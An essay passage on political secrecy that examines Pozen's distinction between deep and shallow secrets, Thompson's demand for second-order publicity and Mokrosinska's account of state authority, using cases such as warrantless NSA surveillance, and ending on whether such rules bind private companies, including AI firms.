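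Pozen remarks, without developing the point, that Americans might have felt differently about declaring war if they had known that it could lead to the use of such devastating weapons. His remark suggests a possibly better test, which is to describe a secret narrowly enough to include whatever would have changed outsiders' decisions. Learning about a nuclear weapon might have changed people's minds about the war, while learning which German cities were on the list would hardly have changed anyone's. The test fits Scheppele's concern with what the target could have done if she had known. However, it makes depth depend even more on the secret's content, and it requires guessing how people would have reacted to something they never heard about.

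The safest course is to state what the secret is when judging how deep it is, as Pozen does with the bomb. Judgments about an AI company will need this too, because its secret might be that it uses AI in its research or that its research now goes three times as fast.

### Four cases

Pozen doesn't score or weight his measures, so grading a secret involves some judgement. He calls the assassination plot a "quintessential deep secret", the intelligence budget not especially deep and the Supreme Court's conferences shallow. The table treats the bomb project as a programme to build a nuclear weapon.

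| Secret | How many know it exists | What sorts of people | How much outsiders know | When they find out | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot against Prime Minister X | A few CIA and White House officials | Very similar | Nothing, and the law suggests there is no plot | After the killing, if ever | Very deep |
| Atomic bomb project | Many workers, but few people outside | Scientists, soldiers and senior officials | That new weapons are likely, but not this kind | After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 | Deep |
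| US intelligence budget | Everyone | The public, Congress and the executive | The rough contours; members of Congress can view the budget itself | Before the money is spent | Shallow |
| Supreme Court conferences | Everyone | The public, the press and lawyers | Which cases the justices discuss, but not what they say | Before the justices meet | Shallow |

The Supreme Court's conferences show why we count the people who know a secret exists. Everyone knows the justices meet in private to discuss cases, and the Court announces its decisions afterwards, so their conversations are a shallow secret. If we counted the people who know the content, the conversations would be among the deepest secrets in Washington, perhaps deeper than the plot, because only the nine justices hear them.

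The bomb project shows that the number of people who know about a secret can be misleading. Tens of thousands worked on it, and they all knew that something was going on, so the number was much larger than for the plot. But most had been told little about what they were building and were under orders not to talk about it, so they could do little to check the project or help outsiders find out about it.

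If the project were described simply as weapons research, it would move from the second row almost to the bottom of the table, since everyone expected such research from the start. The intelligence budget can move up the table when it is described in more detail. It was the obvious objection to Pozen's claim that Congress keeps few deep secrets, and he answers that people know a lot about the budget as a whole. They know much less about what each part pays for, and the money for the plot against Prime Minister X would presumably come from one of those parts.

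## Why deep secrets are thought worse, and when they are not

A secret's depth is how well it is hidden, which doesn't settle whether it is wrong to hide it that well. Scheppele, thinking mainly of bargains between two people, objected to deep secrets because the target never gets a chance to search for them. Pozen's two arguments fit governments better. He argues that deep secrecy leads to worse decisions, and that it is undemocratic even when the decisions are good.

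### The argument from consequences

The argument about decisions has four premises:

1. Officials decide better when outsiders can question and criticise them.
2. A deep secret prevents outsiders from doing this at all.
3. A shallow secret lets them do it to some extent.
4. The usual benefits of secrecy, such as candid discussion and privacy, need only the shallow kind.

If all four are true, officials who make a shallow secret deeper lose something and usually gain nothing.

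The case for outside criticism is familiar. Officials who answer to nobody find it easier to abuse their power, and even honest ones miss things. Members of a close group may want so badly to agree that they stop taking objections seriously, which the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink. *Illegal Secrets* (Condon, 2014) cites psychological research finding that people generally reason better when they expect to answer for a decision.

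Outsiders may also have useful information about a case, but they can't know that they have it if they have never heard of the case. Zacarias Moussaoui, the so-called twentieth hijacker, was in custody before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks found that publicity about his arrest could have helped the counterterrorism agencies work together.

The philosopher Brian Kogelmann argues in *Secret Government* (2021) that openness has costs democracies tend to overlook. Jimmy Alfonso Licon explains the argument in an article for the Independent Institute, a think tank. Voters dislike politicians who change their positions, so a senator who negotiates in public has a reason to keep defending a bill after an opponent has convinced her it is bad. In a closed meeting she can admit the mistake, rewrite the bill or trade concessions. Kogelmann's example is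 the convention that drafted the US Constitution. The delegates met in private and the public saw only the final text, so outsiders could not tell who had changed sides.

This is a good reason to let officials talk in private, but it doesn't support deep secrecy. People knew the convention was meeting, so what the delegates said there was a shallow secret. The senator in the closed meeting also has an opponent there to point out what is wrong with the bill. A few like-minded officials planning something in deep secrecy have no such opponent, so they lose the kind of criticism that Kogelmann wants to protect.

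### The Terrorist Surveillance Program

Deep secrecy may not prevent all criticism, because some people who know the secret may object to it. For example, Thomas Tamm, a US Justice Department lawyer, objected to the Terrorist Surveillance Program.

After the 2001 attacks, George W. Bush's administration had the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, monitor Americans without the court approval that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required. The administration never told most members of Congress. In the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, only John Yoo knew about the programme for nearly two years. The department's inspector general later called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on one lawyer for the first legal assessment. The department wouldn't even give its legal justification to the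 NSA, which was running the programme.

Jack Goldsmith, who later headed the Office of Legal Counsel, told Congress there was "no doubt" that the extreme secrecy around the programme had led to many mistakes. His testimony is the closest this debate has to direct evidence that deep secrecy makes decisions worse. He saw the legal work himself, though his testimony concerns only one programme.

Tamm telephoned *The New York Times*, which reported the programme on its front page on 16 December 2005. His call fits Pozen's idea that people who object to a very deep secret go to the press because they have hardly anyone else to argue with, though Pozen says only that something like this "appears to explain" what Tamm did. One leak can't show how often deep secrets come out this way, because objectors who stay silent go unrecorded. But it shows that a deep secret can become public suddenly, since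 most readers suspected nothing until the day they read the story.

A leak does bring scrutiny, but it comes late and depends on somebody taking a serious risk. The programme was several years old when the public heard of it. Leaking classified information can be a crime, and according to press reports that Condon cites, the Obama administration prosecuted more government employees for it under the Espionage Act than the previous four administrations combined. Fear of a leak might make officials behave better, but it might also make them tell fewer people. So the premise that deep secrecy removes all outside scrutiny is slightly too strong, although it is close to the truth while criticism could still change the policy.

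### Shallow secrets that hide illegality

After December 2005, the public knew that the NSA was monitoring Americans without warrants but not the details, which became a shallow secret. Condon argues that this public knowledge made very little difference until June 2013, even though shallow secrets are thought to allow some scrutiny. That month, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. She says reform became a real prospect only then.

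She argues more broadly that a shallow secret can be as harmful as a deep one when it hides illegal conduct. People who know a secret exists can ask for the documents, but in national security cases American courts usually let the government refuse, and they treat the legality of the hidden conduct as irrelevant. In 2012, a federal appeals court let the CIA withhold documents about waterboarding, a form of near-drowning widely regarded as torture, ruling that it was an "intelligence method". In 2013, Judge Colleen McMahon let the government keep secret its legal case for killing suspected terrorists, including American citizens, with drones. McMahon called her position "a veritable Catch-22", since the government could declare its actions lawful while hiding its reasons.

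The government could also choose which details to release. McMahon described its public defence of the drone strikes as a "relentless public relations campaign". Condon fears that people who see this happening, and see the courts allowing it, will conclude that they have no power over their government and stop paying attention. A deep secret can't cause this harm until it comes out.

The NSA case fits her argument less well than the drone strikes do. Condon notes that the 2005 reports concerned the content of emails and phone calls, while the bulk collection of phone records was a separate programme that came out in 2013. If we describe the surveillance as spying without warrants, it was a shallow secret after 2005, but the collection of phone records was a much deeper one. It wasn't perfectly deep, because newspapers had reported in 2005 that the agency was searching vast amounts of data.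 *The New York Times* also sued, unsuccessfully, for the government's secret interpretation of the relevant law more than a year before Snowden's leak. The early reports also had some effect, since in 2008 Congress authorised the kind of surveillance they had revealed and required the attorney general to give four congressional committees copies of the surveillance court's important rulings. Critics may regard the authorisation as surrender, but Congress could at least debate the surveillance.

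Condon is still right that knowing about a secret doesn't help much if nobody can force an answer. Kitrosser wanted shallow secrets to be politically checkable for the same reason. Condon's remedy is for courts to favour disclosure more strongly the more plausible the claim of illegality. But deep secrets are still no better. The people who sued over drone strikes lost, but if the strikes had been a deep secret, they would not have known there was anything to sue over.

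### Actions and deliberations

Officials can keep a deep secret about an action they have taken or about their deliberations over one. Pozen calls the first kind "consummated" and the second "deliberative". Consummated deep secrets concern deals, spending, troop movements and other actions that affect the world. Deliberative ones concern the existence of the meetings, memos and emails that come before a decision. Either can occur without the other. A group nobody has heard of might choose a policy that the government then announces, and a committee everybody knows about might order a covert operation.

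Pozen expects both kinds to do harm. A secret action leaves the public debating its country's affairs without knowing an important fact. Secret deliberation excludes people who might have objected, so the decision itself is likely to be worse.

The distinction matters to the fourth premise because people often defend secrecy as a way to protect candid discussion. Officials may not take back a bad idea or give unpopular advice unless they know that nobody will publish what they say. But Pozen points out that this only requires hiding what they say. Supreme Court justices seem to discuss cases well enough, although everyone knows when they are meeting. Hiding the meeting as well only lets officials decide without anyone knowing that a decision is coming, and Pozen doesn't think we should automatically count that as a benefit.

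Sometimes the meeting itself is the sensitive part. Suppose a government has sworn never to negotiate with an armed group but has secretly begun to do so. Leaders on both sides could lose their supporters as soon as anyone found out they had met, whatever they had said. Kogelmann's point about politicians who look unprincipled when they make concessions would apply to attending the meeting at all. Pozen accepts that news of a meeting can bring speculation and political pressure, but he thinks officials can live with that as long as their words stay private, which seems right for most meetings but not for this one.

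His argument about privacy is stronger. Most people want governments to keep secret the information they hold about them, such as where they have lived and whom they associate with. But they should also want the rules for collecting and sharing that information to be public, because otherwise officials could use it in ways nobody had approved. Sometimes the existence of a file reveals something private, as with a police file on an informer. Even then, everyone can know that the police keep files on informers without knowing who the informers are.

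### The unknown virus

The hardest cases for the fourth premise are policies that would fail if anyone suspected them. Dennis Thompson observed that some policies need obscurity to work, but he gave no examples. Pozen gives two, and the more obvious is the CIA's assassination plot. The plot would be much harder to carry out if people were on the alert, and the agency has little need for the public's advice on how to do it.

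The other example is more sympathetic. Suppose the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, learns of a new virus in one part of the country. Its staff don't yet know how dangerous the virus is or how it spreads. Even a vague warning might let people take precautions, but it might also cause panic and lead people to shun the infected. The CDC follows a careful internal procedure that it has never made public, and decides to say nothing for now. If the virus turns out to be harmless, the decision may look correct.

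A partial disclosure might not be stable either, and it can't be taken back. Outsiders can combine the disclosed facts with others and work out the rest, and officials can't always tell in advance how much they can safely reveal. People who know that the CDC is withholding something may also make unreasonable demands.

Pozen accepts that deep secrecy can do some good here but questions whether the CDC should be the one to decide. The agency knows more than anyone about the health effects of an early warning, but it has no special expertise in weighing possible panic against people's interest in protecting themselves, which is a judgement about values as much as medicine. If it tells nobody in the White House, Congress or the public, it makes that judgement alone.

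The risk of alarming people may justify hiding the virus from the public for a while, but it gives the CDC much less reason to hide it from everyone. Telling the White House and a few members of Congress would be unlikely to cause a panic, although the risk of a leak matters. And if the virus turns out to be dangerous, people who fell ill during the silence could fairly complain that they would have stayed at home had they known.

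### How much evidence there is

It is hard to test whether deep secrets lead to worse outcomes for the same reasons it is hard to say how often they leak, as Pozen admits. Researchers would also have to measure the quality of policies and estimate how each would have turned out with less secrecy. The deep secrets that have come out might be worse than average, since people like Tamm expose what they think is wrong, or better than average, since officials have the most reason to hide their worst acts carefully. Much of the historical evidence about failures, including the commission's finding about Moussaoui, doesn't separate deep secrets from shallow ones.

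So the argument relies mostly on reasoning about how people behave when nobody can question them. That reasoning is strong enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who defends a deep secret. Pozen claims little more than this. He accepts that deep secrecy sometimes produces better results, but thinks we should be very sceptical of anyone who says it will do so in a particular case.

### The democratic argument

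The democratic argument is that officials act on citizens' behalf and so owe them reasons for what they do, however well things turn out. Officials who keep a shallow secret still have to explain why if somebody asks, but nobody can ask about a deep secret, so its keepers never have to give reasons. Pozen finds this paradoxical because the best justification for a deep secret is that telling anyone about it would defeat its purpose, so its keepers can't offer that justification to the people who are owed one.

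One might reply that having to give reasons can make officials less honest. Licon's article for the Independent Institute describes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's warning that people who expect everything they write to become public may "massage the truth", as when employers write bland references that reveal nothing. It also describes C. Thi Nguyen's argument that experts rely on trained intuitions they can't easily put into words. If they have to justify everything to the public, they may invent reasons that sound acceptable, or do only what they can explain. A CDC scientist might well have this problem with the virus, but she could explain herself to other experts, or to a committee with time to listen, without much of that distortion. If the secret is deep, she doesn't have to explain herself to them either.

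Officials keeping a deep secret may also say that the public would approve if it knew. Pozen doesn't think they can have good evidence for this, because they can't test the public's reaction without making the secret shallower. With a shallow secret, officials can see how people react to the general idea, even if those people don't know the details.

She may have indirect evidence, though, from the governments people have elected, the laws they have supported and their reactions when similar secrets came out. Officials don't need a vote to know that the public wants the CDC to stop epidemics. But this evidence is weakest for the deepest secrets, which are often so deep because nobody expected anything of the kind. Americans in the Second World War had never debated whether their government should test radiation on people, so officials had little basis for claiming to know what the public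 would have said.

Pozen adds that deep secrets distort people's understanding of the world. If the plot against Prime Minister X succeeded, people would see a sudden death and attribute it to chance or blame the wrong person. Their own government would have caused the death using their taxes, and they would go on making political judgements based on a mistake. With a shallow secret, people at least know where their knowledge has a gap.

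He concludes that nothing would justify deep secrets in an ideal democracy, and that the best defence of one in the real world is that it may occasionally be the lesser evil. Much depends on whether citizens could authorise such secrets in advance, which he doubts. Even if that question is left open, the argument from missing reasons is stronger than the one from missing evidence, because officials can sometimes make a fair guess about what the public would accept, but outsiders still have no chance to disagree.

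### When a deep secret is less objectionable

Officials who can't tell the public about a plan can often tell somebody else. Pozen would have them consult Congress, or failing that other agencies, or failing that more people within their own agency. For cases where they believe that none of this is possible, he offers some rules of thumb. Hiding the existence of a policy is less objectionable to the extent that:

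- the officials have clear legal authority to act in that area;
- there is a crisis;
- the policy's aims are narrow and uncontroversial;
- disclosure could do severe damage; and
- the officials acknowledge what they did afterwards, as fully, widely and quickly as they can.

The first and third conditions partly counter the democratic argument. If a public law gives officials the job and hardly anyone disputes the aim, the officials have some reason to believe that people would approve. A crisis and the prospect of severe harm from disclosure counter the argument from consequences, because there may be no time for outside criticism, or the harm may outweigh the benefit of that criticism. Acknowledging the secret afterwards gives citizens the reasons they were owed, though too late to change what happened.

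The virus case meets these standards fairly well. Studying outbreaks is the CDC's job, few people would object to its aims, and it can publish the whole story within weeks. The main doubt is whether a panic was really likely. The assassination plot does badly because the law forbids it, the aim is highly controversial, and the government would probably deny it afterwards.

The Terrorist Surveillance Program is in between on some points. There was a crisis in late 2001, and hardly anyone objected to preventing another attack. The administration argued that oversight would expose its counterterrorism strategy. But the administration bypassed a statute that dealt directly with this kind of surveillance, and monitoring Americans without court approval was neither narrow nor uncontroversial. The crisis also became a weaker excuse as the years passed, because the administration had time to consult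 more lawyers or more of Congress.

Officials who keep a deep secret decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and they may be the people most inclined to see a crisis or to think their aims uncontroversial. Acknowledging the secret afterwards is therefore the most important condition, because it lets other people check the officials' judgement on the others. A promise to acknowledge it is not enough. The CDC, for example, could set a date for publishing its records before it knew whether the virus was dangerous, and give a copy to someone outside the agency who would publish them if it didn't.

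## The demand that the decision to keep a secret be public

If the CDC privately set a date for publishing its records on the virus, nobody outside would know whether it met the date. The commitment would be worth more if people already knew that the agency sometimes holds back early findings about an outbreak, on what grounds, and for how long, all of which they could learn without finding out that there was a virus.

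Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, argues that secrecy is legitimate only if the decision to keep the secret is public. Citizens of a democracy hold officials accountable by judging what they do, but with some policies "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process". For example, the police can't ask voters to approve a raid on a particular house next Tuesday, because the vote would warn the people inside. Thompson compares this difficulty to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, according to which nobody can know both a particle's exact position and its exact momentum.

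For Thompson, the conflict "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself", rather than between democracy and security (quoted in Rahul Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, 2007). Voters chose to have a police force, and they want its raids to work. Insisting on approving each raid would undermine that decision, but if they left everything to the police, they couldn't tell whether the police were carrying it out.

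His answer is second-order publicity, which means openness about the rules and decisions by which officials keep secrets. Officials may hide the content of a policy, but only if people can openly debate the rules that allow it and the reasons for those rules. The police could announce that they plan raids in secret, that a judge has to approve each one, and that they will publish the results. Voters could then argue about whether those rules are good without knowing which house the police will raid next.

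Immanuel Kant's publicity test sounds similar to Thompson's demand that the rule for keeping a policy secret be public. Kant's test condemns any action affecting other people's rights if the principle behind it could not survive publicity. But it requires only that a policy could be public, so it may leave room for actual secrecy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

Concentrating on the rules is practical because a journalist can read and criticize a set of criteria within a day, whereas no outsider could keep up with every classification decision. Thompson reported that American officials were creating more than three and a half million new secrets a year, almost ten thousand a day, and that until recently even the criteria for classifying information had been secret. Federal agencies reported more than 23 million classification decisions in 2008, according to Pozen,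 though the two counts may not cover the same things.

### Limits on duration and extent

A public rule could still allow far too much secrecy, so Thompson also looks for ways to restrict it, such as limiting how long a secret lasts. Police can keep a raid secret until it is over and explain it the next day. The public can then judge it with full information, though too late to stop it. This works well if the policy ends quickly and the officials who chose it are still in office. It works much less well for an intelligence programme that runs for decades, because the people responsible may have retired before anyone can hold them to account.

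The other way is to limit how much the secret covers. Officials can often describe a policy in general terms and withhold only the details that make it work. Gutmann and Thompson would allow particular secrets, such as those about identifiable sources and targets, but forbid general secrets about higher-level plans and goals. Under this rule, the police could hide an undercover officer's name but not the fact that they use undercover officers.

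By this standard, the Bush administration kept some very general secrets. Pozen points out that it didn't disclose its decision that the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners in wartime, did not prevent the CIA from holding unacknowledged prisoners at black sites. In August 2002 its lawyers also concluded that neither the international convention against torture nor the federal law against it restrained the president in wartime. The public learned of their memo only when it leaked in spring 2004. The administration might have argued that prisoners who knew its interrogation methods would train to resist them, but that hardly justifies hiding its view that the law didn't bind the president.

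The line between general and particular secrets isn't always clear, because it depends on the level of description. "The CIA plans to kill a foreign leader" is a particular secret compared with "the United States carries out covert operations", but a general one compared with the plan to kill Prime Minister X next month. Pozen accepts that drawing a principled line may be quite difficult, but he thinks any serious attempt would still reduce deep secrecy, since officials would have to disclose something at a more general level.

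### Consent in three steps

Second-order publicity also offers a way for people to consent to secrets they don't know about. Pozen describes it in three steps:

1. At Time One, the public decides what kinds of information officials may hide and how much openness it is willing to give up.
2. At Time Two, officials act in secret under that rule, and the public can't tell whether it would approve of what they are doing.
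3. At Time Three, the public learns what they did and evaluates it.

Election counts are a rough example of a secret kept by public decision. People accept in advance that officials shouldn't release any results until the polls close, because early results could sway those who haven't voted yet. The officials keep the numbers secret for a few hours and then publish them, and people don't feel cheated by the wait.

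Pozen considers such an arrangement a victory for democracy, not just a concession to necessity, provided that officials apply the rule faithfully. It is rational for citizens to want some secrecy because it can give them things they value, such as frank advice to ministers and surprise in war. Their consent at Time One is never fully informed, and they may be appalled at Time Three, but they can then vote the officials out, punish anyone who broke the rule, or change the rule.

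He argues that this breaks down for deep secrets. At Time One, voters would have to let a small group of like-minded officials pursue policies that nobody else could find out about, check or influence. Pozen thinks there is arguably no rational way to consent to future actions that one won't understand at all. Voters who tried would be giving up self-government in that area, which he compares to voting to give up the right to vote. He also doubts that a statute authorising deep secrecy could contain limits clear enough to count as law. Time Three is also a problem, because people can't review something they have never heard of unless the officials choose to reveal it.

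People often consent to things they can't foresee. A patient going under anaesthetic authorises the surgeon to deal with whatever the surgeon finds, but the patient knows that there will be an operation and what it is for, and she expects to hear about it when she wakes up. Voters could pass a similar law, allowing an intelligence agency to hide a certain kind of operation for ten years and requiring it to publish everything afterwards. That looks like real consent. But everyone would then have reason to think that such operations were probably going on, so the operations would no longer be deep secrets under that general description.

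Pozen's conclusion is therefore partly true by definition, because a rule specific enough for voters to know what they are agreeing to also makes the secrets kept under it shallower. The argument is still useful because, for any particular secret, we can ask whether the people who accepted the rule could have had that sort of thing in mind.

### Why requests are not enough

Freedom of information laws can't enforce openness about records that requesters don't know exist, because requesters have to describe the records they want. Pozen calls this a problem of prerequisite knowledge, and it affects every mechanism that works only when somebody asks.

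Congress could let people make vaguer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, but a request for "all records of anything surprising" would produce more records than the agency or the requester could handle. The Bush administration made matters worse with long delays, refusals to waive fees and broad use of the law's exemptions. Pozen thinks campaigners are right to fight these practices, but expects that ending them would do little about deep secrets. The law may even encourage deep secrecy, because people can request any document they have heard of, which gives officials a reason to hide that a document exists.

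Lawsuits have the same weakness, but judges can still help a little. A document that the government hands over in one case may contain a hint of another secret. Judges can also insist that the government claim secrecy for specific information, not for whole categories of activity, and give more weight to its claims when several agencies have examined them. Pozen expects these measures to be of limited use against secrets that the people suing barely know about.

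### Reports, registers and briefings

Officials can disclose things before anyone asks. The US president or his subordinates already send Congress dozens of annual reports, and they must also report certain specific acts, such as supplying arms to foreign governments or authorising covert action. Most of these reports are unclassified, though some have a classified annex. An official who fails to report something may get away with it, but he has broken the law, so Congress and the courts have a stronger case against him if the omission comes out. But Congress can't list in advance everything it will want to know, and if it asked for everything, its staff could never read it all.

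Pozen suggests three ways to handle this. One is to require officials to say what types of activity they have undertaken, why, by what process and under what legal authority, without giving the details. For example, Pozen endorses Kitrosser's proposal that the president publish a notice whenever he changes, suspends or waives a published executive order. Otherwise the classification rules that citizens can read might not be the ones that officials follow.

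Officials can also give the public one version and legislators a fuller one. The 2008 change to American surveillance law did roughly this. The public still gets only overall statistics, while the four committees see the surveillance court's important rulings. Finally, officials can report how they interpret the law, since what a president believes he is allowed to do is a good clue to what he will do. The legal scholar Neal Katyal proposed that the president notify Congress whenever he decides a treaty doesn't apply to a particular conflict. If this requirement had existed after the 2001 attacks, and the administration had obeyed it, Congress would have heard about the Geneva Conventions decision years before the leaks.

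Sweden goes further, with government departments keeping an official register of the documents they produce, apart from internal working drafts. People who consult a register like this may not be allowed to read a document, but they can see that it exists, so they know what to ask for. This addresses the problem of prerequisite knowledge. The register also makes it harder for a document to disappear unnoticed. It doesn't help much when nobody writes a decision down, or when a document has a vague title like "Regional planning, part 3". Pozen thinks that copying Sweden would be costly for the United States and suggests listing only the types of documents or plans as a cheaper alternative. Even a register that only officials could consult would make an agency's secrets less deep.

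Reports usually arrive after the event and give recipients no chance to argue back, so Pozen also wants officials to consult the widest group they safely can, starting with Congress, while plans can still change. He would strengthen the Gang of Eight by letting cleared staff attend its briefings, which he considers the simplest and most important reform. Congress could also enlarge the group or rotate its members. Inside the executive branch, Katyal would copy the State Department's Dissent Channel, which lets foreign service officers challenge policy without fear of reprisal.

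A briefing for eight legislators isn't publicity in Thompson's sense, however good the discussion is. But the rules for who gets briefed, on what subjects and how soon can be entirely public, and voters can decide whether eight people are enough.

### Rules too general to give notice

A rule can be public and still reveal almost nothing, as the rules on military secrecy did at the time of the radiation experiments. Five days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Cheney said on television that the government would "have to work sort of the dark side". Pozen thinks this may have been the closest the administration came to announcing its new programmes of detention, interrogation and surveillance in advance. Almost no one watching could have worked out from this that the government would set up secret prisons.

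Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, examines a more respectable rule, which allows secrecy to protect the sources and methods of intelligence. One example strongly supports it. Before Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and if the government had made their contents public, Japan would have changed its codes. But officials can also use the rule in much weaker cases, when the other side already knows about the method or the intelligence hardly matters to any decision. Citizens who accept the rule because of the codebreakers may also be accepting secrecy in the weaker cases.

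Chinen concludes that democratic principles raise the right questions about this kind of secrecy but don't always settle them. He recommends asking officials difficult questions, especially before a war or when civil liberties are at stake, and heavily discounting the argument for secrecy if their answers are poor. His example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the US government defended partly with classified information about Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists. The government's claims turned out to be false.

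This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks publishing a rule is enough. It is less serious for Thompson, who wants people to debate the rule, because in a debate they can object that it is too vague. Regular reports by type of activity would also help, since people could see how officials had used the rule and decide whether they had meant to allow those uses.

### The regress

Even with a good rule, somebody has to decide whether a particular case falls under it. If that decision is also secret, the public can't tell whether officials are following the rule. We could demand a second public rule about how to apply the first, but somebody would have to apply that one too, and so on.

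How serious the regress is depends on what has to be public. If officials must acknowledge each decision to keep something secret and explain why, people can challenge them, and there is no regress. But this requirement rules out all deep secrets, along with some shallow ones that would be hard to acknowledge one by one. If only the general rules for keeping secrets have to be public, officials have much more freedom, and the regress becomes a real problem.

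This worry also arises in practice. Citizens who read the statute that the Terrorist Surveillance Program bypassed were worse informed than if they had never heard of the statute, because they would have concluded that the government wasn't monitoring Americans without a court's permission. The rule that officials followed was secret. The legal scholar Dakota Rudesill defines secret law, in words quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, as legal authorities that require compliance but "are classified or otherwise withheld from the public". One reason for secret law that *Secret Law* considers is the need to keep secret programmes secret. By that reasoning, a secret programme justifies a secret rule, so people lose second-order publicity where they need it most.

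Reporting requirements can fail in the same way. Two legal scholars, Dawn Johnsen and Trevor Morrison, proposed requiring the attorney general to tell Congress whenever he interprets a statute to avoid a conflict with the Constitution. Pozen points out that the attorney general could secretly use the same technique on the reporting law.

Emergencies create another version of the problem, which Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, discusses in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), an essay for the Blog of the APA. Suppose a rule allows secrecy only when a threat is serious enough. When an unforeseen threat appears, officials can argue that the threshold should be lower this time. They can say the same about the next threat, and eventually the threshold limits nothing. She cites the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, who asks us to list every emergency that would justify suspending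 the law and then imagine one that isn't on the list. The government could claim that this emergency justifies suspending the list as well.

In a similar case in Britain, the government kept Cabinet discussions of military action in Iraq secret by using a ministerial veto that the freedom of information law allows in exceptional circumstances. The Information Commissioner warned that the most significant minutes would "always be the ones to attract the veto". The veto was becoming routine for the most important records, but the public knew that the minutes existed and that ministers had blocked their release, so the commissioner could object. That is considerably better than what happened with the surveillance programme.

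The regress can stop if someone independent of the secret-keepers sees how they apply the rule. The public then needs to know who that person is and what powers they have, but not what they see. The surveillance court has this role in the United States. Critics call it a rubber stamp because it approves nearly every request. Pozen replies that it often makes officials change a request first, and that agencies have to justify what they do when they go before it. But the court can judge only the requests that officials bring, and the administration didn't go to it for the Terrorist Surveillance Program. An independent check can keep officials honest about how they apply a rule, but it can do little about officials who ignore the rule unless someone leaks or investigates.

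### Policies that notice would ruin

Suppose a finance minister plans to devalue her country's currency on Friday. If people expect it, they will sell the currency now and perhaps force her to devalue early, so when a reporter asks about it on Wednesday, she denies it. If Parliament passed a public rule allowing ministers to lie about devaluations, nobody would believe their denials, so even a notice this general would make the lies useless. Thompson's demand therefore seems to rule out such lies.

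A policy might not survive public debate for two reasons. Notice might help the people the policy is aimed at, as with the currency traders, or citizens might refuse to allow the policy. The second reason probably applies to the radiation experiments on people, since public debate would have threatened them mainly because voters might have said no. The demand for publicity is meant to stop policies that citizens would reject.

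The first group may be fairly small. Criminals know that the police use informers, and governments know that other governments try to break their codes, yet both practices still work. The secrecy of the atomic bomb could have met the demand if the public rule was general, but not if it was specific. Germany would have learned nothing from a rule that the government might develop new weapons in secret, but it might have learned a great deal from one that mentioned nuclear weapons.

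Some defenders of secrecy would keep a few necessary policies even while accepting that they fail the test. Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the deep secrecy of the bomb project by arguing that self-preservation is the most basic task of a democratic government. In her essay for the Blog of the APA, Mokrosinska replies that necessity can't give officials authority in advance, because the next emergency would override any limit on it. But she doesn't conclude that they must never act on necessity. She borrows the philosopher David Owen's distinction between justifying an action, with reasons available beforehand, and vindicating it afterwards. A vindicated action is still wrong, but, all things considered, there is no reason to regret that someone did it.

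This fits the finance minister quite well. She has no permission to lie, but once the devaluation is over she can admit that she did and ask the public to forgive her. Mokrosinska leaves open how vindication should work, for instance whether courts should excuse officials or the public should judge them. Vindication may also reward luck, because people tend to be kinder to a reckless decision that turned out well. And if officials never reveal a deep secret, nobody but themselves can vindicate it, so even this alternative needs something like Time Three.

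### Authority and the right to withhold

Mokrosinska has also questioned whether citizens need to approve a government's secrecy in this way. Most writers on the subject, including Thompson, ask how a democratic government ought to use its authority, while she asks what that authority is. Philosophers often describe political authority as content-independent, meaning that people should obey a legitimate law because the right body made it, whether or not they agree with what it requires. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, argues that a government's right to rule includes a right to secrecy, and that democracy requires less openness than people usually assume. If a decision's authority doesn't depend on its content, hiding some of that content need not undermine the authority.

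In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), Mokrosinska reaches a similar view by starting from the public's right to know. Many people believe in a right to know what the government is doing, but they disagree about which information it covers. In a democracy, the legislature settles this, and in doing so it also decides what the state may withhold. In 2013, for example, the European Court of Human Rights upheld a Belgrade organisation's right to information held by the Serbian Intelligence Agency, because Serbia's own information commissioner had ordered the agency to release it. Mokrosinska takes this to show that national law determines what the human right to know includes.

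Mokrosinska's argument counts against the idea that officials must justify each secret to the public separately. It is less convincing as a reason to do without public rules. People can have a duty to obey a government and still be entitled to question it, and a covert operation abroad does not depend on their obedience. Mokrosinska accepts part of this. She denies that states have a right to privacy because such a right would put secret policies beyond accountability. Her account of the right to know also relies on legislation, and anyone can read the exemptions in a freedom of information law and campaign to change them. A government that followed her account would in practice meet much of Thompson's demand.

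Thompson's and Mokrosinska's views would lead to different conclusions about a legitimate legislature that secretly decided what to keep secret. Thompson would have to reject the arrangement, because nobody could debate the rule. If the right to secrecy comes from the right to rule, it is harder to see what the legislature has done wrong. Mokrosinska might answer, as she argues in her 2026 essay, that authority depends on principles that also limit it. But she would then need a principle requiring some openness about the rules, which is close to what Thompson proposed.

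## Whether a rule made for governments binds a private company

Thompson requires the decision to keep a secret to be public because officials act for citizens. A company doesn't act for the public in this way. Nobody elected it, it can't tax anyone, and people who dislike it can usually buy from someone else.

A carmaker might keep a finished design for a new model secret until the launch, and an AI company might keep secret that its own systems have made its research ten times as fast. If the carmaker doesn't owe the public disclosure, it isn't obvious why the AI company should.

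### The objection

Officials have to justify what they hide from the citizens they act for, whereas anyone who wants information from a private company has to justify why they should have it. A person doesn't need permission to keep her plans to herself, and neither do people who pool their savings to start a business. On this view, a company doesn't have to defend its silence unless it has deceived someone or broken the law.

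A company may also own what it hides. American officials have often claimed that the government owns its information much as a private citizen might, but Pozen finds the analogy very unattractive. Intellectual property law is meant to respect individuals and encourage competition and creative work, and he thinks it makes no sense to treat a government as that kind of owner. He also thinks the analogy stifles criticism and conflicts with the principle that the people rule. These reasons don't rule out the analogy for companies, which compete, create things, and don't govern anyone.

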